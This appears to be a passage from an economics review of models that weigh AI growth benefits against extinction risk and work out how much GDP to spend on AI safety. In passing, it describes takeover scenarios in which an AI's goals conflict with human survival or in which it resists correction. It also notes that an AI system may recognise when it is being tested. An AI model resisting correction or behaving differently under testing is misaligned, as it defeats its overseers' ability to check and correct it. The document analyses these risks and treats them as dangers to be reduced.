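Jones's second model lets welfare unfold over time and offers a single choice, to adopt the AI or do without it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. With AI, it grows by 10 percent or, in the extreme case that he calls a singularity, becomes infinite immediately. The price is a one-off chance that everyone dies at the moment of adoption. The planner should adopt the AI if that chance is below

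1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI).

If γ = 2 and utility is measured so that an average American has 6 today, utility cannot exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth. Ordinary growth would close half of that gap within 35 years. At Jones's effective discount rate of 2 percent, which includes 1 percent for ordinary mortality, total welfare is 325 without AI and 350 with infinite consumption. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent. Growth of 10 percent brings total welfare to about 342, which justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent.

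If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing.

### Why longer lives can justify more risk

An AI that multiplied consumption might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The effective discount rate then falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, total welfare with AI is

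7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458.

The first term is what people would have if they were always at the ceiling, and the second is the shortfall while consumption is still finite. The acceptable risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent, which is about six times the acceptable risk for growth alone.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
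|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units." Only their sum affects a person's chance of being alive at a given date, so a fall in one can offset a rise in the other. Extra consumption, by contrast, adds little utility at high incomes. This is why the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would still double, from 4.9 percent to about 10 percent, if AI cut mortality by a tenth instead of half.

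### Why Growiec and Prettner tolerate so little

Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious answer in the 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*. They argue that explosive growth requires AI to take over the main economic and political decisions, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. After a takeover, they consider four outcomes:

- The AI's goals match human welfare and remain open to correction. Consumption grows rapidly for ever, with no extinction risk. They call this "cornucopia."
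- The AI's goals conflict with human survival from the start, and everyone dies at once.
- The goals fit at first, but circumstances change and the AI resists correction, so people die out later.
- Side effects of growth, such as pollution or dangerous weapons, build up and raise the hazard rate.

They compare these gambles with a world in which AI never takes over and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. In their baseline, where γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI brings 30 percent growth, the planner accepts a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but the table it describes has 0.0028 as a fraction.) The planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, or roughly a 1.2 percent chance of extinction after 50 years. If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption,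 the planner practically never accepts the AI.

The first three thresholds are forms of the same result. In this calibration, cornucopia is worth only about 0.28 percent more than life without AI. At a 3 percent discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 percent of total welfare, and a 1.2 percent chance of losing everything after year 50 lowers expected welfare by about the same amount.

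The gain is tiny because people today are already extremely well off in their model. Their tables imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is barely worth living. An American consumes close to $47,000 a year, so the threshold is in effect about one dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, people already enjoy 99.5 percent of the maximum possible utility, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of six. Replacing 430 with six and keeping their other assumptions gives a tolerated risk of about 16 percent.

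This difference could reverse the decision. The 0.28 percent figure is below every estimate of AI extinction risk that Growiec and Prettner collect, including the 0.38 percent from superforecasters. But the 16 percent figure is within the ranges quoted for Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run the AI companies Anthropic and xAI. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that almost any extinction risk is too high therefore depends on an implausible value of life as well as a ceiling to utility.

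They also estimate how much consumption society would give up to remove the danger if nobody could stop AI. For this estimate they use logarithmic utility, because at higher γ their planner would give up almost all consumption. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, avoiding a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of consumption every year for ever. Avoiding certain extinction in 100 years is worth 92 percent. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1 percent chance 50 years later is worth 25 percent.

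These are shares of a consumption path that grows by 30 percent a year. A society that gave up 87.5 percent of it would return to today's standard of living in about seven years. The figures also assume that giving up this consumption removes the whole risk, so they are not budgets for safety research (see "How much of GDP to spend on reducing AI risk").

### Whose loss counts

Growiec and Prettner's main calculation leaves out the possibility that AI lengthens lives. They mention that AI might cure diseases but treat this as reducing the background risk of extinction, which is very small if one counts only natural causes. Ordinary mortality is far higher. If one percentage point of their 3 percent discount rate represents ordinary mortality and AI halves that mortality, the tolerated extinction risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 17 percent, even with their own value of life.

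Whether longer lives should count in this way depends on population ethics. Jones's planner adds up everyone's welfare, and his model keeps the birth rate the same when people live longer. Halving mortality therefore raises population growth by half a percentage point a year, and the planner's whole gain from lower mortality comes from having more people alive at each date. If births fell as much as deaths, the population would be the same size with or without AI, and the acceptable risk would drop from 29 percent back to 4.9 percent.

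Jones tries to show that the fixed birth rate doesn't matter with an example in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. A planner who does not discount the future would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent in exchange for the longer lives. But the population doubles in this example too, so it doesn't answer the objection.

A selfish person who discounts the future at 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of dying faces the same formula as Jones's planner, and would accept the 29 percent risk whatever happened to births. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain that a selfish person has no reason to distinguish personal death from human extinction. People who care about their descendants do, because new births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

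Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people now alive. He compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone will eventually die without it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and AI could hold their mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, leaving them about 1,400 years. AI then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, so the 97 percent limit reflects only one of several interests and is not a recommendation for humanity.

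The table compares these views. The second and fourth rows are calculated from Bostrom's and Jones's formulas, and the rows that count everyone use γ = 2.

| Whose welfare counts | What AI brings | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, no discounting | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% |
| People now alive, 3% discount rate | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 44% |
| Everyone, birth rate unchanged | 10% growth, mortality halved | 29% |
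| Everyone, births fall as much as deaths | 10% growth, mortality halved | 4.9% |
| Everyone, little discounting, birth rate unchanged | Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 91% |
| Everyone, little discounting | Infinite consumption only | 3.1% |

Giving more weight to future people therefore has opposite effects depending on what AI does. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because extinction would destroy a vast future for the sake of a small improvement. If AI also makes the population grow faster for ever, the acceptable risk rises, because a lower discount rate increases the value of that growth by more than it increases the loss from extinction. In the 91 percent case, halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes the future worth about 11 times as much. Any eventual limit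 on population would remove most of that gain.

Other total-utilitarian variants show the same sensitivity. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* (Houlden, 2024) adds population growth to Jones's stopping rule. If the population grows at rate n while the AI runs, the rule becomes v(c) = g/(δ − n). With γ at 2, a hazard of 1 percent and population growth of 0.5 percent, society runs the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5, and the chance of extinction rises from 4 to 10 percent. If n is as high as δ, society never switches the AI off.

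In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) assumes that AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent, which raises the accepted risk from 30 to 52 percent. If the planner instead values the logarithm of population, so that extra people count for less when there are already many, the accepted risk is 36 percent. It falls to 8 percent with a function that reduces the value of extra people more sharply. The 36 percent figure is doubtful because the calculation sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, and the choice of zero point affects any comparison with extinction. Still, the planner should clearly accept less risk to increase a large population when each additional person adds less value.

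### What society would have without AI

All these results also depend on how much the economy would grow without AI. Jones's stopping rule assumes that growth ends when the AI is shut off. When Houlden allows 2 percent growth without AI and lets the danger unfold over time, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 under nearly logarithmic utility. Jones's second model already assumes 2 percent growth without AI. If the economy would otherwise stagnate, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would rise from 7.1 to 14.3 percent.

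Ordinary growth also affects how patience changes the risk people would accept. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher one-off risk. This holds in their tables for logarithmic utility, but at γ = 1.5 the tolerated risk falls from 0.28 percent to 0.08 percent when the discount rate drops from 3 to 0.2 percent. Utility has a ceiling at γ = 1.5, so ordinary growth would eventually make people nearly as well off as AI would. Greater patience therefore adds more weight to the permanent loss from extinction than to the mostly temporary benefit of AI.

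There may also be options between ordinary growth and an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner describe a world in which people keep control of powerful AI and growth is faster but not explosive, but they don't use it as the alternative to a takeover in their calculations. If that world safely offered 5 percent growth, the acceptable extinction risk calculated with Jones's value of life would fall from 16 percent to about 10 percent. Likewise, in medicine, if safer tools could deliver half of the fall in mortality that Jones imagines, his acceptable risk would fall from 29 percent to about 18 percent.

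A world without advanced AI also has extinction risks, as Bostrom stresses. Suppose they amount to 0.1 percent a year and AI would eliminate them. The acceptable risk from AI then rises from 4.9 to about 10 percent at γ = 2, with 10 percent growth and no fall in mortality. With a discount rate of 0.1 percent, eliminating this hazard doubles the value of the future, and the acceptable risk could be nearly 50 percent. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI might equally increase the other dangers, for instance by designing pathogens.

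### When the risk is neither known nor fixed

The models assume the planner knows the probability of extinction. For a one-off gamble, uncertainty about that probability makes no difference by itself, because only the average matters. In Jones's example, where the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent, a planner who thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent should treat it as 5 percent and narrowly refuse. But learning the true risk before deciding would be worth about 2.6 percent of all future welfare, because the planner could then go ahead if the risk were zero and refuse if it were 10 percent.

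Uncertainty about the hazard does change the decision when society chooses how long to run the AI. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs it for 40 years if the hazard is 1 percent and not at all if it is 2 percent. A planner who considers the two equally likely runs it for seven or eight years.

Society can also reduce the risk by spending money or by waiting for safety research to progress ("When waiting buys safety"). Jones notes that his limits apply only once further delay would no longer make the AI safer. A 3 percent risk might be below the limit and still be a bad gamble if a year's work could halve it.

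Making AI safer can also encourage people to use it sooner. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors should be willing to take larger risks. Better safety techniques could therefore raise total risk if they lead such actors to deploy a system they would otherwise have considered too dangerous even for themselves.

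## How much of GDP to spend on reducing AI risk

In Jones's earlier models of AI, society can only accept the danger or go without the technology. In his 2025 paper, he assumes that somebody will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics.

### From the value of life to a share of GDP

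US agencies value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. GDP per person is about $86,000, according to an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school. Americans should therefore be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove a 1 percent risk from AI. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of GDP, which Jones rounds to 5 percent. The calculation counts only people now alive.

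This figure is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. Growiec and Prettner's much larger estimates of willingness to pay are also upper limits of this kind. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the limit would fall to a little over 1 percent of GDP. The yearly limit also depends on how soon the danger comes. The working paper's conclusion places the danger in the next decade, which would double the yearly limit to 12 percent, but the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), refers to "the next decade or two."

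Jones compares AI with Covid-19. During the pandemic, Americans lost nearly 4 percent of GDP by cutting back activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

The pandemic loss, however, was 4 percent of roughly one year's GDP. At the same rate, a 1 percent risk would justify giving up about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for a decade. And 1.3 million Americans died despite the lost output. Jones sees little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount to give up. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that society would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

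### The spending model

In the model, people have income y, spend x on safety and consume the rest, c. At the end of a period of T years, everyone dies with probability δ(x). People choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·D·V.

V is the welfare they get from the rest of their lives if they survive, and D is the discount factor for the wait. (Jones writes D as β.) The best x satisfies the first-order condition

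u′(c) = −δ′(x)·D·V.

The left side is the welfare lost by giving up one more unit of consumption. The right side is the reduction in risk from spending that unit on safety, multiplied by the value of surviving.

The mitigation function, which says how spending lowers the risk, is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. (The section "Risk that spending cannot remove" covers the rest.) N is the number of people, and α measures how effective their spending is. This α is unrelated to the exponent in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard function.

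Jones chooses α so that, in his baseline, spending a year's GDP on safety would eliminate half of the removable risk. He also assumes that the risk without spending, δ₀, is 1 percent, that the removable share of it, φ, is one half, and that the period lasts ten years. Spending one year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, and a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent.

With s as the share of GDP that goes to safety, Jones rearranges the first-order condition into

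s/(1 − s) = (elasticity of risk to spending) × δ(x) × (value of remaining life ÷ consumption).

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones uses 0.01 as a cautious value. Multiplying this by a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption gives 1.8 percent of GDP.

### Jones's results

Solving the model in full gives much larger shares. Each row below changes one assumption from the baseline.

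| Case | Best share of GDP, per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% without spending | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% without spending | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
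| Value of life is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Value of life is $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best share of GDP to spend, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the possible risk reduction. In the last row, the future generation is as large as the present one, and each of its members has a whole life to lose instead of half of one.

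Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The initial risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove from 0 to 100 percent, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate ranges from 0 to 99 percent. The best budget averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent.

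Counting one future generation raises the average best budget to 18.4 percent of GDP and cuts the share of runs in which the best budget is zero to 15 percent. If the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average is 20.7 percent of GDP, and the best budget is zero in 13 percent of runs.

Optimal spending is zero when the safety gained from even the first dollar is worth less than a dollar. In Jones's calculations, this happens if the initial risk is only 0.1 percent, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

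### A mismatch in the units

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending a year's GDP costs $86,000 per person and lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life. Yet optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years. That costs about $136,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000.

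The cause appears to be a mismatch in units. Spending in the model is a share of ten years' income, but the value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption. As a result, the model understates the cost of safety by a factor of ten.

The next table keeps Jones's other baseline assumptions and compares his method with a calculation that measures both sides in the same units.

| Risk without spending | Best share, Jones's method | Best share, consistent units |
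|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With consistent units, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. Jones's figure of 15.8 percent of GDP is correct for a risk of 10 percent, not 1 percent. Of the twelve cases in his table, only the one that counts a future generation still has a positive budget, about 5 percent of GDP. In his simulations, the share of runs with any spending falls from two thirds to roughly 15 percent, or to about half if the risk can be as high as 10 percent. His August 2025 slides and Gilson's article repeat the original results.

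After the correction, large safety budgets are justified only if the risk is higher than 1 percent or the spending is more effective than Jones assumes, but the correction does not show that safety spending is a waste.

A simple rule makes this easier to see. Suppose society raises its yearly safety budget by 1 percent for the whole period. The extra cost per person is 1 percent of s × income × T. The benefit is 1 percent of the elasticity × the risk × the value of a life. At the best budget, the two are equal. Dividing by T and by income gives

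s = (elasticity of risk to spending) × (yearly risk) × (value of life ÷ income per person).

A 1 percent risk over ten years is 0.1 percent a year, and $10 million divided by $86,000 is 116. With an elasticity of 0.1, the best share is 0.1 × 0.001 × 116, or about 1.2 percent of GDP, which is roughly $360 billion a year for the United States. With Jones's cautious elasticity of 0.01, the best share is 0.12 percent, or $36 billion.

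The elasticity usually changes with the amount spent, so the rule is a condition that the best budget must meet. In Jones's baseline function, the elasticity is about 0.04 at 1.2 percent of GDP and lower at smaller budgets, so no positive budget meets the condition. For the elasticity to be 0.1 at 1.2 percent of GDP, early spending would have to be much more effective than it is in his function.

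### A list of programmes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start with a list of programmes that the US government could fund, rather than a formula for what money can achieve. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1.85 percent, which gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in one.

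Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley expect a set of programmes for preventing catastrophes to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, or about 0.13 percent of GDP a year, and to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, that would save about 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, so the benefits are 1.6 times the cost.

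These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. With that cut, a value of life of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the case does not depend on concern for future generations.

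The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement and the weak point of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. A reduction of 0.06 points would be enough for the programmes to break even. But $400 billion is 1.3 percent of a year's GDP, and spending that much lowers the risk by only 0.0045 points in Jones's baseline function. Shulman and Thornley therefore assume that money is more than 20 times as effective as it is in Jones's baseline, which is the main reason their programmes pass the test and his baseline does not.

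Of the roughly $320 billion in their itemised costs, $300 billion is for defences against pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. This is a good argument for spending $1 billion a year on AI safety, but not for spending 1 percent of GDP.

### Actual spending

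In 2017, the world spent about $9 million on AI safety, according to a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Spending is now far higher. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025. Longview's published total then rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026, a pace of about $350 million a year. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million, so the three funders would give nearly $500 million that year if Longview kept up its pace.

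Other donors, governments and AI companies' safety teams add to that spending. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts US spending at $1–2 billion a year but gives no source. Even $2 billion is less than 0.01 percent of US GDP.

In his August 2025 slides, Jones describes spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of GDP, as "straightforward to justify." That comes to about $2,900 per American over a decade. At $10 million per life, the spending breaks even if it lowers extinction risk by about 0.03 percentage points, which is 3 percent of a 1 percent risk. This reduction is nearly three times what his baseline function predicts for the same money, but it is modest compared with the effectiveness that Shulman and Thornley assume. The case for $100 billion is therefore much more plausible than the case for 15.8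 percent of GDP.

### How far the risk estimates can be trusted

Jones's 1 percent is a round number. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper at a conference, warns that overconfidence and the framing of questions may distort such answers. In his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he also quotes critics who think the survey's questions reflect the views of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording shifted researchers' answers by implausibly large amounts.

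The best budget depends heavily on these estimates. With an elasticity of 0.1, a 5 percent risk within ten years justifies spending 5.8 percent of GDP, but the same risk spread over a century justifies only 0.6 percent. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent risk by 2100 justifies spending about 0.06 percent of GDP, or $18 billion a year. That is still at least nine times the essay's estimate of current US spending.

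Jones's simulations do not fully account for this uncertainty. In each run, the planner knows the true risk and how well spending works, and Jones averages the budgets the planner would choose. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing which run describes the world. With consistent units and Jones's ranges, that budget is zero if the risk could lie anywhere between 0 and 2 percent, and about 5 percent of GDP if it could lie anywhere between 0 and 10 percent. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the higher risks are credible, which no survey can settle.

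### What people pay to avoid extinction

Judith Chevalier, another economist who discussed the paper, doubts that people value survival as highly as the $10 million figure implies. In her comment, *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), she looks at US spending on asteroid deflection. She guesses that about $3 billion halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would devastate the country. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. If Americans value their lives at only that much in this setting, the rule above gives a best share of 0.09 percent of GDP instead of 1.2 percent.

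People may care more about extinction than the low figure suggests. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults said NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that the public may have trouble judging very small probabilities, and that each country may hope others will pay (see "When no single planner sets safety spending"). Both problems could be worse for AI, where nobody can calculate the odds.

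Chevalier's method also treats the average cost of saving a life as the most that people would pay. American car buyers spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save about 5,000 lives, according to Platypus Economics. That is $1.2 million per life, while regulators value a life at $10 million. Airbags therefore cost much less than the lives they save are worth, and the same may be true of asteroid defence. Chevalier acknowledges that her inference works only if each extra dollar of asteroid defence buys as much safety as the last.

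Another objection is that money can save lives far more cheaply elsewhere. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the point that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000. *The non-EA argument* replies that people would pay $10 million to save a life, even though saving one costs $5,000.

That reply works for a government choosing between safety and its citizens' consumption, but a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should compare the cost per life saved. Shulman and Thornley's programmes would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, on their cautious assumptions. The cost falls to $16,000 with their preferred estimate of the reduction in risk. Both figures are well above GiveWell's, although they leave out future generations.

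*The non-EA argument* also extends Jones's model to include concern for strangers, which it measures using foreign aid budgets. Even this small amount of altruism raises the essay's estimate of the best share of GDP to spend from 1.8 to 4 percent. The 1.8 percent is Jones's rough figure, so his problem with units affects both numbers, but the increase shows how much a purely selfish calculation can leave out.

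### Whether the field could use the money

A budget of $100 billion would be at least 50 times the essay's estimate of current US spending. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year, including equipment, that budget would pay for 200,000 researchers. Training that many people would take time. Even if spending doubled every year from $1.5 billion, it would take six years to reach $100 billion, which is more than half of the decade in Jones's model.

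Charitable donations are unlikely to close the gap. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that philanthropists may soon be able to spend $37–100 billion a year on all causes combined. Even at the top of that range, every dollar would have to go to AI safety to match Jones's $100 billion.

Besides research, safety budgets can pay for computing power for tests, stronger security at AI companies and defences against engineered viruses. But Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically, which he thinks will not happen because the technology is too valuable. Lashkari similarly observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. If they are right, much of what society gives up for safety would be economic growth and earlier medical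 advances, which Jones's model leaves out. The safety budget would then be part of a larger decision about how fast to build AI ("When waiting buys safety").

Spending $100 billion well would be difficult, but that isn't an argument against spending $5 billion, because the elasticity is probably high at first and falls as the best projects run out of staff.

### Average and marginal returns

The best budget depends on how much the last dollar reduces risk, not on the average reduction per dollar. Suppose the risk over the next decade is 1 percent at the current spending level of $1.5 billion a year, with a constant elasticity of 0.1. Each doubling of the budget then cuts the remaining risk by about 7 percent. The rule uses the risk that remains after spending, so the best share is about 0.7 percent of GDP rather than the 1.2 percent implied by the initial risk. Spending that much, nearly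 $220 billion a year, would lower the risk to about 0.6 percent.

The reduction of 0.4 percentage points is worth about $39,000 per person and costs about $6,000. The average return is more than six dollars for every dollar spent, but the last dollar buys only about a dollar's worth of safety. Doubling the budget again would cost another $6,000 per person and add only about $4,000 worth of safety.

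Today's spending is so far below $220 billion that this distinction hardly matters for the next billion dollars. On the same assumptions, doubling the present budget would cost about $44 per person over the decade and buy safety worth nearly $7,000. But the $7,000 estimate depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured at any level of spending ("How fast the returns to safety spending diminish").

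## How fast the returns to safety spending diminish

Safety spending has diminishing returns when each further unit removes fewer percentage points of risk than the last. This is the usual case, because a sensible government or donor funds the best projects first. If s is the share of consumption that society gives up and δ(s) is the resulting hazard, then δ falls more and more slowly as s rises.

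Spending can have diminishing returns in this sense and still remove a constant fraction of the remaining risk. If every $1 billion halves a risk that starts at 8 percent, the first billion removes 4 percentage points, the second removes 2 and the third removes 1.

### Three formulas that start out alike

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model uses the power function x^β, where x = 1 − s is the share of feasible consumption that society keeps. Jones's mitigation function is based on exponential decline, e^(−ks), in which each equal increase in spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk that spending can reduce.

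In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive another formula from the way safeguards work. Each unit of consumption carries a small risk p of causing a catastrophe. A safeguard assigned to that unit fails with probability q. If there are n safeguards and they fail independently, all of them fail with probability q^n, so the remaining risk is p·q^n. Society makes safeguards with whatever it does not consume, so n = (1 − x)/x. Adding up the risk from all A·x units of consumption gives approximately

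δ = p·A·x·q^((1−x)/x).

If q is one half, a society that keeps half of its feasible consumption can afford one safeguard per unit, which halves the risk from that unit. A society that keeps a tenth can afford nine safeguards per unit, which cut the risk to 1/512 of what it would be without them.

The next table compares the three formulas at a fixed level of technology, with β = 2, k = 2 and q = 0.37 so that spending the first 1 percent of consumption on safety removes about 2 percent of the risk under each formula.

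| Consumption given up | Risk left, power function | Risk left, exponential decline | Risk left, independent safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 37% | 18% |
| 90% | 1% | 17% | 0.001% |

A society that has never given up more than a tenth of its consumption would have little evidence for choosing between these formulas. But the long-run results depend on the bottom row, because the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation eventually gives up more than 90 percent of consumption.

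### When safeguards fail together

The formula for redundant safeguards gives such favourable results because it assumes that safeguards fail independently. Suppose each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. Three independent safeguards all fail only 0.1 percent of the time, and a fourth would cut that by another 90 percent. Now add a 1 percent chance of something that disables every safeguard at once, such as a war or a shared flaw. All three safeguards then fail 1.1 percent of the time, and a fourth cuts that by only 8 percent. Adding more safeguards cannot bring the figure below 1 percent ("Risk that spending cannot remove").

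Failures can also be correlated because nobody knows how good a type of safeguard is. Ten tests of an AI system may all miss the same danger if the system can recognise when people are testing it. Suppose that all safeguards in use in a given year have the same failure probability q, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and takes a new value each year. The average chance that n of them all fail is

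∫₀¹ qⁿ dq = 1/(n + 1).

One safeguard still halves the risk on average, but nine now leave a tenth of it instead of 1/512. The fraction of risk left is 1/(n + 1), which equals x, so the hazard becomes p·A·x². This is the power function with α = 1 and β = 2, the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. With their other parameters, the hazard on the optimal path eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, compared with 1 percent a year if the safeguards fail independently.

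### Estimating β from a list of programmes

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also try to estimate β. They start from Shulman and Thornley's judgement that $400 billion of well-chosen programmes would lower a 1.85 percent risk of catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

That is a cut of about 5.4 percent, which leaves 94.6 percent of the risk. If world consumption grows by 2 percent a year from $72.5 trillion and the interest rate is 5 percent, ten years of it are worth $626 trillion today. The programmes cost 0.064 percent of that, so x is 0.99936. Solving 0.99936^β = 0.946 gives

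β = ln(0.946) / ln(0.99936) ≈ 87.

This is a lower bound, because Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points more likely, which would make β about 490. Comparing the cost with US output instead of world consumption would lower the bound to roughly 40. In Jones's baseline, initial spending is about as effective as with a β of 3.5.

The simulation's β of 2 is far below all of these estimates. With a β of 87 and the other parameters unchanged, the planner would already be giving up about 3.5 percent of consumption, and the hazard would be about 0.005 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent. After three centuries, society would be giving up 13 percent of feasible consumption instead of 97 percent, and the chance of permanent survival would be above 99 percent instead of 65 percent.

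These results are implausibly good, because they extend an estimate for the first 0.064 percent of consumption to much larger shares. With β at 87, giving up 1 percent of consumption removes 58 percent of the risk, and 5 percent removes 99 percent. Nothing in Shulman and Thornley's list of programmes supports reductions this large. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves warn that the calculation cannot show whether β stays constant.

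The contents of the list suggest that it does not. Most of the money would go to defences against pandemics. But in the estimates by Toby Ord that Shulman and Thornley use, engineered pandemics account for only about 0.3 points of the 1.85 percent risk. If pandemic defences produced the whole 0.1-point reduction, they would already have removed a third of the pandemic risk, and even perfect defences would leave about five sixths of the total. (Shulman and Thornley think the true pandemic share is higher, because Ord's figure counts only pandemics that permanently destroy humanity's potential.)

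The 1.85 percent also covers disasters that humanity might survive. It includes a 5 percent risk of full-scale nuclear war over a century, while Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1 percent. A programme could therefore greatly reduce the risk of the disasters Shulman and Thornley count while doing little to reduce the risk of extinction.

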